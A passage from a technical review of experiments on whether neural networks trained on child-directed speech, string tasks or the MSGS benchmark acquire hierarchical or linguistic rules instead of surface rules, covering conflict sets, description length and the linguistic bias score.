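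Berwick and colleagues replied that a child who knows that sentences contain phrases could still form questions by moving the first auxiliary. Testing this would require pairing each type of grammar with both kinds of question rule and comparing the combinations, which Perfors and colleagues had not done. Perfors and colleagues doubted that rules for moving words are the right way to describe what speakers know.

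Berwick and colleagues also object that a model of word strings leaves out meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that can fly eat?", although that would be a sensible question. Speakers know which meanings a sentence can't have, but a learner could produce every correct question without knowing this.

### What a network's success or failure can show

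Neural networks can help test the claim about children's input because researchers know every sentence in a network's training data. If a network with no built-in hierarchical bias learns the main-auxiliary rule from realistic input, then the rule can be learned from that input without such a bias, though children might still learn it another way.

Failure shows only that this network's bias was insufficient under this training procedure. Another general-purpose learner might succeed on the same sentences, and the same network might succeed after more training, as Murty and colleagues' transformers did.

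Lan and colleagues try to draw a stronger conclusion from networks' failures by treating networks as stand-ins for a good general-purpose learner. They accept that nobody knows these networks' biases in detail, but they think a bias against patterns in language is unlikely because engineers have spent decades making networks better at capturing them. That assumption is doubtful for question formation, where several standard architectures learned the first-auxiliary rule when the training questions fitted both rules.

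### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the North American English part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They removed the children's utterances, which left 9.6 million words, and used 90% of them for training. By one estimate, American children hear 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the training set was near the low end of that range.

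In the first experiment, the networks learned to predict the next word better than a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. The researchers then tested ten networks of each type, differing only in random seed, on groups of six questions. They made each group from one statement, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", by copying either auxiliary to the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main auxiliary or neither from its original position.

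The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second-rarest choice for both architectures. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one. Short stretches of that question, such as "has seen a boy try", are ordinary English, so the networks may have relied on local word sequences. Just 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers' put the main auxiliary at the front and either deleted it from its original position or left a copy there.

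A second experiment tested whether networks can relate a question to its statement, which a test of single questions does not show. The researchers extracted 10,870 pairs of statements and questions from CHILDES and trained networks to produce the question from the statement. Some networks had first learned next-word prediction on the whole corpus. On ordinary test pairs, the networks began nearly every question with the right word. On the conflict set, both architectures followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the main-auxiliary rule. Learning next-word prediction first made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

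Many answers in the second experiment followed neither rule. For some pairs of auxiliaries, the networks usually put the same word at the front whether it was the first auxiliary or the main one. For others, they usually began with an auxiliary that was not in the statement. Scoring the answers only against the two candidate rules would have hidden these patterns.

Yedetore and colleagues concluded that a learner can capture the statistics of speech to children without acquiring the main-auxiliary rule. Their results can't establish whether every learner without a hierarchical bias would fail to acquire it. The researchers think this is likely, because LSTMs and transformers are the best general-purpose models of text. But their networks had no access to tone of voice, visual surroundings or meaning, any of which might help a child find the phrases in a sentence. The networks did receive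 speech already divided into words, though, whereas children have to find the word boundaries themselves.

The finding also conflicts with Mueller and Linzen's result that a small T5 usually moved the main auxiliary after pretraining on speech to children. That network learned question formation from synthetic sentences and had a different architecture and pretraining task, so differences in content between the two sets of child-directed speech may not explain the conflict.

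### Sentences with two gaps

Lan and colleagues tested a different part of grammar, the relation between fillers and gaps. In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "who" is the filler and the missing object after "with" is the gap. Each requires the other. Some parts of a sentence, called islands, cannot normally contain the gap, which is why "I know who Mary's talking to insulted John" is ungrammatical.

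Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) reported that networks learn these restrictions from text, and argued that this undermines the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for fillers and gaps. Lan and colleagues tried two exceptions, in which a second gap makes the first one acceptable:

- **Parasitic gaps:** "I know who Mary's talking to insulted today", where both "to" and "insulted" lack an object.
- **Across-the-board movement:** "I know who Mary talked to yesterday and will insult tomorrow", where each half of the sentence has a gap.

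Their measure was surprisal, which is high when a network gives a word a low probability:

S(word | context) = −log₂ P(word | context)

For each sentence, the researchers compared two continuations. One puts an object, such as "John", in the second gap, and the other leaves it open and continues with a word such as "today". Let Δ be the surprisal of the object minus the surprisal of the word after the open gap. When the sentence has a filler, Δ should be positive, because only the open gap is grammatical.

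But a network may prefer "John" to "today" just because it is a more common word. Lan and colleagues therefore also compared each sentence with a version that has "that" in place of the filler and an object in place of the first gap:

difference in differences = Δ(with filler) − Δ(without filler)

This is positive if the filler makes the gap relatively more expected. It cancels a constant preference for one word over the other.

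In a manuscript version of the same paper, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022) reported that four networks passed this more lenient test on 69% to 98% of the parasitic-gap items and 90% to 99% of the across-the-board items. They treated even the highest scores as failures, because many of the errors were on simple sentences that people judge easily. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, do not require perfect accuracy in their own tests, since people also make mistakes.

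One of the four networks, an LSTM, was trained on about as many words of Wikipedia as a child hears in eight years. GPT-2, an early large language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 730 years. If a network does poorly after training on far more text than a child receives, it might be incapable of learning the construction, since too little text is probably not the problem.

Lan and colleagues checked this with a control task in which they retrained the LSTM on Wikipedia with 5,440 parasitic-gap and 2,980 across-the-board sentences added. Its score on the lenient test rose from 77% to 100% for parasitic gaps and from 88% to 98% for across-the-board movement. The improvement suggests that the original text had too few useful examples. The researchers kept word combinations from the test sentences out of the added examples, but the same artificial grammars produced both sets, so the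 LSTM may have learned particular sentence patterns instead of the general rule.

Critics of the argument have criticized both the learners and the test sentences. In *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), the CoLa Reading Group questions using language models as stand-ins for good general-purpose learners without considering whether they are cognitively plausible. The group also asks how anyone could decide whether such models are neutral about language.

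In *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) argued that some of the test sentences were ambiguous. A network could read "John's talking to" as "John is talking to", which may remove the island. The table shows how often GPT-2 passed each test on parasitic gaps.

| Sentences | Items | Δ with filler is positive | Difference in differences is positive |
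|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8,064 | 5.6% | 68.8% |
| Original without the ambiguous items | 5,760 | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| New | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Removing the ambiguous items made little difference, so the ambiguity can't explain most of the original failure. The new sentences also had simpler subjects, such as "the story about", and filled the second gap with names such as "Anna" where the original example had "you". A name is usually less predictable than "you", which could raise Δ whether or not the network had learned the grammar. The measure designed to cancel such effects rose much less. Pistotti and colleagues call their findings preliminary because they used only ten new items.

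### Removing direct evidence from a natural corpus

McCoy and colleagues used an artificial grammar, so they could guarantee that no training question favoured either rule. With a natural corpus, researchers can only search for direct evidence and delete it, and any remaining sentence might still provide indirect evidence. Removing the examples they defined and found therefore doesn't guarantee that the corpus is ambiguous between the two rules.

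Yang and colleagues used PoSH-Bench, a set of training corpora and tests covering four constructions. Each test compares an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one.

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
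| Binding (whom "herself" refers to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The corpora had 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. In the three smaller ones, about three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including conversations with children and film subtitles, and the rest was simple written English. The researchers made a version of each of these three with the direct positive evidence removed, and a matching version with that evidence put back at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for binding.

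They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models, using three seeds for each kind of network. A model passed an item if it gave the acceptable sentence lower perplexity than the unacceptable one, meaning it predicted the acceptable sentence better. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training text | Questions | Islands | Binding | "Wanna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, 10 million words, filtered | 60.7% | 58.3% | 45.3% | 77.4% |
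| Transformer, 10 million, filtered | 55.7% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 77.7% |
| Transformer, 50 million, filtered | 53.8% | 72.2% | 65.1% | 84.9% |
| Transformer, 50 million, evidence put back | 54.1% | 76.2% | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Transformer, 100 million, unfiltered | 51.9% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 92.1% |

Transformers scored above chance on all four constructions after 10 million filtered words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers can learn hierarchical patterns indirectly. That evidence is weaker for two of the constructions. The 5-gram model cannot represent a relative clause of any length, yet it did better than the transformer on questions and about as well on "wanna". Short word sequences must therefore be enough to identify many of the acceptable sentences, as they were in Reali and Christiansen's test.

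The transformers clearly outperformed the 5-gram model on binding, especially with more text. But a simple linear rule that matches "himself" or "herself" to the nearest noun before it also works in the example pairs that Yang and colleagues give. In Petty and Frank's test sentence "The boy by the king sees himself", that rule picks the king, while the hierarchical rule picks the boy.

Putting the direct evidence back had no consistent effect. For transformers trained on 50 million words, it raised the score for islands and lowered the scores for binding and "wanna". One possible reason is that the direct evidence for question formation consists of long, complex sentences, so deleting them also leaves a simpler corpus. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that sentences outside their definition of direct evidence may contain important cues.

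More text helped with most constructions but not with questions, where the transformers were no better than chance after 100 million words. The original GPT-2, which learned from 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%, so this architecture can do better with enough data.

Children seem to need less language input than transformers to learn binding. In one study cited by Yang and colleagues, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at about six, whereas the transformers reached only about 75% after 100 million words. The comparison is rough, because the children formed sentences or acted them out, while the networks were tested only by comparing probabilities. It still suggests that children learn in a better way or have information that the text lacks.

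Yang and colleagues then tried to close the gap by giving small transformers three extra biases, using 10 million words of training text:

- **Nested brackets:** the network first trained for 2,000 steps on sequences of matching brackets, which might encourage it to look for nested structure.
- **Sentence structure:** training pushed the network's attention to follow the grammatical links between words, which a parser had worked out beforehand.
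- **Limited memory:** the network initially paid less attention to distant words, and this restriction faded during training.

The last of these imitates a young child's short memory. It changes the attention score between a word at position i and an earlier word at position j:

score = usual score − 0.6^t × (i − j)

Here t is the number of passes through the training data. The penalty grows with the distance between the words, and each pass shrinks the penalty by 40%.

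The network with sentence structure did best on three broader grammar tests, but the differences on PoSH-Bench were smaller and less consistent. Sentence structure helped with questions and binding, while the combination of brackets and limited memory helped with islands. No bias improved performance on all four constructions. This doesn't rule out a single innate bias in children, since the researchers tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings.

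### Evidence that appears only in a first language

Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network can learn a hierarchical bias in one language and use it in another in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* They used the poverty-of-the-stimulus design but did not claim to settle the debate about children. They trained each network first on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian or Japanese, then on English Wikipedia text without the relevant evidence.

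The test was subject-verb agreement, with the same two rules as in tense reinflection. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb could agree with "dogs" or with "donkey". The researchers used a parser to find sentences that had another noun between the subject and the verb, or that had deeply nested clauses. They removed both kinds from the second-stage English text. In the first stage, some networks trained on text without them, and others on text in which they made up half the sentences.

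The networks were small GPT-2 models, and each stage went through 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) eight times. The table shows accuracy on CLAMS, a set of artificial sentence pairs, averaged over three seeds, where chance is 50%.

| First language | No evidence in first stage | Evidence in first stage | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% | 5.5 |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% | 1.7 |
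| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% | 1.0 |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% | 0.5 |

When both stages were in English, the networks with first-stage evidence still chose the wrong verb on more than a third of the pairs. The gains from other languages were very small. On a second test made from naturally occurring sentences, English again gave a clear gain, from 61.4% to 69.9%, but the German result fell by 2.5 points. That test had far fewer items, and the statistical analysis found no reliable effect for any language except English.

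Yamaguchi and colleagues suspected that shared words carried the bias from one stage to the next. To test this, they gave every second-stage token a new identity, so even a network trained on English in both stages had to relearn "the". The gain for English fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When the two stages shared just 1,000 tokens, the gain rose to 5.8 points, but only late in the second stage.

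The networks may have learned an agreement rule that could apply to new words, but had no way to connect those words to it. The researchers froze the transformer layers during the second stage, so those layers could not adapt to the new vocabulary. Ordinary multilingual training updates those layers too, and Yamaguchi and colleagues caution against extending their findings to it.

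## String tasks with four training examples, and a third rule that fits them

A corpus of speech is too large for anyone to list every rule that fits it. Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What they do when in doubt*, went to the other extreme and trained networks on a handful of very short examples. One of their tasks has only four:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| aaaaaaaaa | a |
| aaaabaaaa | b |
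| bbbbbbbbb | b |
| bbbbabbbb | a |

They compared two rules. The hierarchical rule outputs the middle symbol. It is called hierarchical because each string can be read as nested pairs of matching symbols around a centre, a simplified version of the nesting in English sentences. The linear rule outputs the fifth symbol from the left. Every training string has nine symbols, so the fifth is always the middle one.

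The test strings had between two and six symbols on each side of the centre. In "aabaa", for example, the middle symbol is "b" and the fifth is "a".

Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained LSTMs with attention, LSTMs without attention, transformers, and convolutional networks, which process the input through a sliding window, here three symbols wide. They trained 100 networks of each type, changing only the random seed.

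### Perfect agreement and description length

Their first measure, the fraction of perfect agreement, is the share of seeds whose networks follow a rule on every test string. A network that departs from the rule on even one string doesn't count, so an architecture can score zero for both rules even if its networks follow one far more often than the other.

The second measure, description length, can detect such a leaning. The researchers train a network on the four examples and record how improbable it finds a rule's answers to a first block of test strings. They then add those strings and answers to the training data, retrain the network from the same starting weights, and move on to the next block. The total is

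L = −Σ log p(answer | input, all earlier blocks)

A rule's description length is the surprisal from the tests on fillers and gaps, summed over the test strings and measured in nats (natural logarithms instead of base 2). It is short if the network assigns high probability to the rule's answers from the start or learns to do so after a few examples.

| Network | Perfect agreement: middle | Perfect agreement: fifth | Description length: middle | Description length: fifth |
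|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no attention | 5% | 0% | 31.0 | 61.8 |
| LSTM, attention | 30% | 0% | 26.3 | 57.2 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 100% | 202.6 | 0.0 |
| Transformer | 69% | 0% | 4.8 | 35.0 |

McCoy and colleagues had found that LSTMs prefer linear rules, but Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that transformers, and to a lesser degree LSTMs, prefer hierarchical ones. They attributed the difference to dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. They used a rate of 0.5, compared with 0.1 in the earlier work. But without dropout, their LSTMs had no significant preference for either rule, so dropout may not explain the whole disagreement.

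The preferred rule could also depend on the training example. In another task, the networks were trained on a single example in which a row of a's became a row of b's twice as long. When the example turned 20 a's into 40 b's, 94% of the LSTMs without attention doubled the length of new inputs. When it turned 10 a's into 20 b's, 95% added ten to the length. The transformers and convolutional networks always repeated the memorized output.

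### The rarest symbol

In *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Wilson and Frank (2023) noticed that a third rule, which they called the counting rule, fits the four training examples: output the least frequent symbol that appears in the input. This gives "b" for "aaaabaaaa" and "a" for "aaaaaaaaa", where no other symbol appears.

The original test could not distinguish counting from hierarchy, because the odd symbol was always in the middle. Wilson and Frank therefore moved the symbol to other positions.

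| Input | Middle symbol | Fifth symbol | Rarest symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |
| aaaab | a | b | b |

With only two possible outputs, the three rules cannot all give different answers to the same string, so researchers have to look at the pattern of answers across strings. An answer of "b" to "aabaa" eliminates the linear rule, and an answer of "b" to "abaaa" eliminates both the linear and the hierarchical rules.

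Wilson and Frank used the same architectures and training settings as Kharitonov and Chaabouni, again with 100 seeds each. This time 79% of the transformers followed the counting rule perfectly, and 84% of the convolutional networks followed the linear rule. No network followed the hierarchical rule perfectly. The transformers in the original experiment had probably also been outputting the rarest symbol, which happened to be in the middle.

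None of the LSTMs followed any of the three rules perfectly. On strings where the middle and fifth symbols differ, the median LSTM chose the middle one 87.5% of the time without attention and 75% with it. Some of those strings, such as "aabaa", also have the rarest symbol in the middle, so counting could account for part of this apparent preference for hierarchy.

The new test also can't distinguish "output the rarest symbol" from "output the symbol that occurs once", because each mixed string contains exactly one odd symbol. A conflict set can only rank rules that give different answers on it, and adding a third rule to the comparison doesn't show that there is no fourth.

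Kharitonov and Chaabouni had allowed for a third rule in a task about tripling. A network trained to turn 10 a's into 30 b's might triple the length of a new input or add 20 to it. They also considered a mixed rule, doubling the length and adding 10, and 92% of the LSTMs without attention followed it perfectly. If they had tested only for tripling and adding 20, they would have found that almost none of these networks followed either rule.

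### Variable lengths, recursion and brackets

Four strings represent a language poorly, so Wilson and Frank tried three changes that might encourage hierarchical answers. First, they trained networks on 40 mirror-image strings of 3 to 11 symbols. The linear rule no longer fitted, because the middle symbol's position now varied. That symbol was still the rarest in every mixed training string, as in "abababa", but it was the most common in the test strings, as in "abbba".

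Second, they made short strings more frequent than long ones, as happens when a recursive process adds a pair of matching symbols and then has a fixed chance of adding another. Third, they added brackets to show the nesting, so that "babab" became "[b[a[b]a]b]". The table shows the share of networks that followed a rule perfectly.

| Training strings | Transformers: rarest symbol | Convolutional networks: middle symbol |
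|---|---|---|
| Variable lengths | 100% | 0% |
| Variable lengths, brackets | 70% | 74% |
| Recursive lengths | 95% | 0% |
| Recursive lengths, brackets | 18% | 55% |

With variable lengths alone, all four architectures leaned towards counting. The recursive distribution shifted the LSTMs and convolutional networks towards the middle symbol, though none chose it consistently. Transformers favoured counting in every version, though few did so perfectly in the last one.

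Brackets helped the convolutional networks most, but they also created a shortcut. The middle symbol is the only one with "[" right before it and "]" right after it, so a network can find it by detecting that three-symbol sequence, without tracking any nesting. The sequence fits exactly inside the convolutional network's window, and Wilson and Frank suspected that the convolutional networks were using this shortcut.

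### Composition or memorization

Kharitonov and Chaabouni's other disputed task tests whether networks can combine a familiar word with a familiar modifier. The networks learned 40 input symbols, each with its own output symbol. They also saw 6, 24 or 36 of those inputs preceded by "thrice", with the output repeated three times. They were then tested on "thrice" followed by each of the remaining symbols. A network following the composition rule writes three copies of the correct output, while one following the memorization rule ignores "thrice" and writes one.

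The more "thrice" examples the researchers used for training, the fewer they had left for testing. Perfect agreement is easier on a short test. For example, a network with a 90% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, is more likely to get every answer right when there are fewer questions.

| "Thrice" examples in training | Test strings | Imagined network's chance of a perfect score | Convolutional networks with perfect composition |
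|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 3% | 0% |
| 24 | 16 | 19% | 13% |
| 36 | 4 | 66% | 75% |

The hypothetical network never improves, but its chance of a perfect score rises about as steeply as the real networks' scores. So the rise in perfect agreement is weak evidence that more examples strengthened the preference for composition.

Description length gives better evidence. For the convolutional networks trained on 6 examples, memorization had a shorter description length than composition, at 29.7 nats against 131.6. With 36 examples, composition had the shorter one, at 1.4 nats against 49.9. Each comparison uses the same test strings for both rules, so the shrinking test set cannot explain the reversal. For the transformers, memorization had the shorter description length at all three training sizes, but this also depended on the settings, and composition was shorter with much larger embeddings.

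Wilson and Frank removed the confound by using 100 symbols and testing every network on the same subset, none of which had appeared with "thrice" in training. Only 3 of their 300 convolutional networks gave the same kind of answer throughout, and only one of those consistently produced three correct copies. No LSTM or transformer was consistent. However, the larger vocabulary meant that "thrice" appeared in training with at most 36% of the symbols, compared with 90% in the original experiment. This lower coverage, as well as the longer test, could have made the answers less consistent.

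They also sorted the answers into 22 patterns instead of two. If A is the correct output symbol, composition gives AAA and memorization gives A. LSTMs often wrote BBB, three copies of a wrong symbol, or ABB, the correct symbol followed by two copies of a wrong one. With more "thrice" examples, transformers wrote BBB about as often as A. On average, more than 97% of the wrong symbols in these longer answers had appeared with "thrice" in training. The networks had evidently learned which outputs tend to accompany "thrice", a rule that neither original hypothesis covers.

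Wilson and Frank count ABB as compositional in a broad sense, since "thrice" determines the length and the other input supplies A. That reading is generous, because a rule for combining the two inputs should also determine the other symbols, and individual networks did not settle on a particular B.

The networks did better when training showed a word in more combinations. Wilson and Frank used SCAN, a set of English-like commands that networks translate into a robot's movements. When "jump" appeared only by itself in training, the convolutional networks had slight success with longer commands containing it, and the other networks had none. When training included "jump" in other combinations but never modified by "twice" or "thrice", all four architectures translated most of the withheld commands correctly. They tended to do worse when "jump" came directly before "twice" or "thrice", a word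 pair they had never seen in training.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a network trained on many small invented languages, in which every rule produced between two and eight words. The network could learn a new meaning of "thrice" that called for two to eight repetitions, but not one that called for nine repetitions or a single copy.

### Unplanned rules in brackets and birds

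Even a complete list of the rules that fit the training data might leave out the one a network uses on the conflict set. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could classify the training strings correctly by checking either for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or for proper nesting. The conflict set consisted of strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested.

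Most networks clustered around one of these two rules. A third group accepted a conflict string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. That rule would misclassify half of the bad strings in training, yet these networks scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. They must have used something else on ordinary strings and relied on the first bracket only in unfamiliar cases. Li and colleagues suspect the first-bracket rule was left over from early training, because it appeared only in one-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

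Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, showed that the choice between counting and nesting also depends on which ambiguous examples the training set contains. With the original data, networks rejected an average of 31% of the badly nested conflict strings. The researchers then added strings that were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but all 100 retrained networks followed the counting rule. Adding a different kind of string that both rules reject raised the average rejection rate to 50%.

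An ideal learner choosing between two fixed rules would not change its odds after seeing examples that fit both. But a network can implement each rule with many settings of its weights, and an example may restrict the settings for one rule more than those for the other. So a preference measured on one ambiguous training set may not hold on another, even if the same two rules fit both sets.

Untested rules also complicate research on animals. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, crows produced nested sequences by pecking bracket symbols in order. Rey and Fagot proposed a simpler explanation, which appears in the review *Sequences and animal intelligence*. In training, the last two symbols always had a box around them, so the crows could learn not to start with those. They had also learned which closing bracket followed each opening one, and not to peck a symbol twice. Together, these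 habits produce a nested sequence without any rule about nesting.

### The same answers from different mechanisms

A network's answers may match a rule on every test string without showing how the network computes them. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in seed. They replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match that prompt. Networks with similar accuracy relied on one head, two heads, or at least three for the same task.

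Looking inside a network can also mislead. Li and colleagues found attention heads that tracked where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule. The researchers then forced all the heads in each network to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one kind of nesting-related head followed the rule less often, as expected if the head helped apply it. But networks with the more common kind followed it more often, so those heads had been hindering use of the rule, even though networks that had them usually followed it.

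## The Mixed Signals Generalization Set: linguistic against surface cues

A result from one string task may be peculiar to that task, so *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares 20 pairs of cues in the same way. It introduces the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), a collection of tasks in which a network sorts English sentences into two classes. In each ambiguous task, a linguistic cue, such as the form of the main verb, always predicts the same label as a surface cue, such as whether the word "the" appears.

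The researchers tested RoBERTa, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text by filling in hidden words. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples of one task. Only the fine-tuning data was ambiguous, so a preference between the cues could come from the pretraining text as well as from the architecture. The researchers varied the amount of pretraining text to see how the preference changed.

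Warstadt and Bowman (2020) had tested BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, on question formation and other structural rules of English, and concluded that it probably acquires a structural bias from pretraining. This fits the later finding that pretrained transformers usually move the main auxiliary. MSGS covers more kinds of cues and tests how much pretraining text a model needs to acquire such a bias.

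### Four linguistic cues and five surface cues

| Kind | Cue | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | The first word is "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | The sentence exceeds a set length | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | The sentence contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
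| Surface | The sentence is in title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |
| Linguistic | There is an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Linguistic | There is an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | The sentence has a control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | The main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |

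A network can detect the surface cues from the identity, position, number or capitalization of words. The linguistic cues require some knowledge of grammar. In the control construction "Sue is eager to sleep", for example, Sue is both the person who is eager and the person who would sleep. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks almost the same, but "likely" describes the event and not Sue. (The name has nothing to do with control tasks.)

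Pairing each linguistic cue with each surface cue gives 20 ambiguous tasks. There are also nine control tasks, one for each cue. Each ambiguous task has 50,000 sentences and each control task has 30,000.

A program generated the sentences from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries. Some sentences describe unlikely events, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes", but none of the cues depends on plausibility.

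The researchers also tried other linguistic cues and excluded several that their models could not learn. One was whether a sentence contained a pair of antonyms, which only the model with the most pretraining learned in the control task. The final set therefore favours cues that a model can learn from relatively little text.

### One paradigm of eight sentences

The program generated the sentences for the ambiguous tasks in groups of eight, called paradigms. This paradigm comes from the task that pairs the "-ing" cue with the presence of "the".

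| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes |
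| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | Yes | Yes |
| Auxiliary | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | No | No |

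The training pair is ambiguous because both cues give the same label. Every sentence in the paradigm has exactly one "-ing" verb, so a network can't use the linguistic cue just by detecting that ending. It has to determine whether the verb belongs to the main clause.

The inoculation pair uses the same templates as the training pair but separates the cues. In some experiments, the researchers added a few of these sentences to the training set, always labeled according to the linguistic cue.

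The test pair, which is the task's conflict set, also separates the cues, but it uses new templates. Warstadt and colleagues changed the templates because a network can score perfectly on familiar ones by memorizing them, even when the labels are random. For cues that depend on particular words, such as irregular verbs and adjectives, they also used different words in training and testing, so a network that had only memorized a list of irregular verbs would not recognize the new ones.

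The auxiliary pair uses the new templates, but both cues again predict the same label. Errors on these sentences suggest that the network handles the new templates poorly, whichever cue it relies on.

This check can also expose an unplanned rule. In the two training sentences above, the main verb is also the first verb, so "answer 1 if the first verb ends in -ing" gives the right labels. On the test pair, that rule gives the same answers as looking for "the". On the auxiliary pair, it gets both sentences wrong, while looking for "the" gets both right. The full task makes this rule less useful by varying where the clauses appear across templates.

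### The linguistic bias score

To measure a network's preference, Warstadt and colleagues compared its answers on the conflict set with the labels that the linguistic cue predicts. Their linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the two, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of yes-or-no labels:

score = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of sentences the network labels 1 when the linguistic cue also predicts 1, and TN is the number it labels 0 when the cue also predicts 0. FP is the number it labels 1 when the cue predicts 0, and FN is the number it labels 0 when the cue predicts 1.

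Suppose a conflict set has 100 sentences with linguistic label 1 and 100 with linguistic label 0. A network assigns label 1 to 80 sentences in the first group and label 0 to 70 in the second, so TP = 80, FN = 20, TN = 70 and FP = 30.

score = (80 × 70 − 30 × 20) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90) = 5,000 / 9,950 ≈ 0.50

This network agrees with the linguistic cue on 75% of the sentences. A score of 1 means that every answer follows the linguistic cue. A score of −1 means that every answer follows the surface cue, because the two cues always predict opposite labels on the conflict set.

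A score near 0 could mean that the network is guessing, or that it requires both cues at once, like the learner that answered A only for red triangles. A network that requires both cues answers 0 to every conflict sentence, so the formula divides zero by zero, and software usually reports the result as 0.

### Thirteen models and 3,471 runs

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also used RoBERTa base, the publicly available version, which other researchers had pretrained on about 30 billion words.

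The researchers fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, one without inoculation and three with different amounts of it. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment to the weights. That makes 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

Passing a control task shows that a model can learn a cue when no other cue competes with it. Most models did almost perfectly on most control tasks. The exceptions were the adjective and control-construction tasks, on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly. If a model scored below 0.7 on a control task at a given learning rate, the overall comparison excludes its results at that rate for every ambiguous task with that cue.

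Because of the exclusions, the overall results for different models don't always cover the same tasks. A model that failed both difficult controls at one learning rate would lose 10 of its 20 ambiguous tasks at that rate.

Without inoculation, RoBERTa base was the only model with an overall linguistic bias, though it still followed the surface cue much of the time. The other 12 models clearly favoured surface cues.

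### Inoculation as a measure of strength

Two models trained on fully ambiguous data can both follow the surface cue, even though one would need much less contrary evidence to stop following it. To measure this difference, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with inoculation sentences (10, 30 or 100 sentences in a training set of 10,000).

| Pretraining text | Preference without inoculation | Inoculation at which the linguistic cue began to win |
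|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | No complete switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Linguistic overall, but often surface | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer examples to switch from surface to linguistic cues. The experiment could therefore distinguish the models trained on 100 million words from those trained on 1 billion, although both groups favoured surface cues on the ambiguous data.

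The learner in the earlier Bayes' rule example assumes that one label in a hundred is wrong. Ten inoculation sentences would multiply its odds in favour of the linguistic rule by about 10²⁰, enough to overcome almost any prior. Many of the networks still followed the surface cue after ten such sentences, so they were not updating on the evidence as this learner would. They may have memorized the few exceptions and used the surface cue for everything else.

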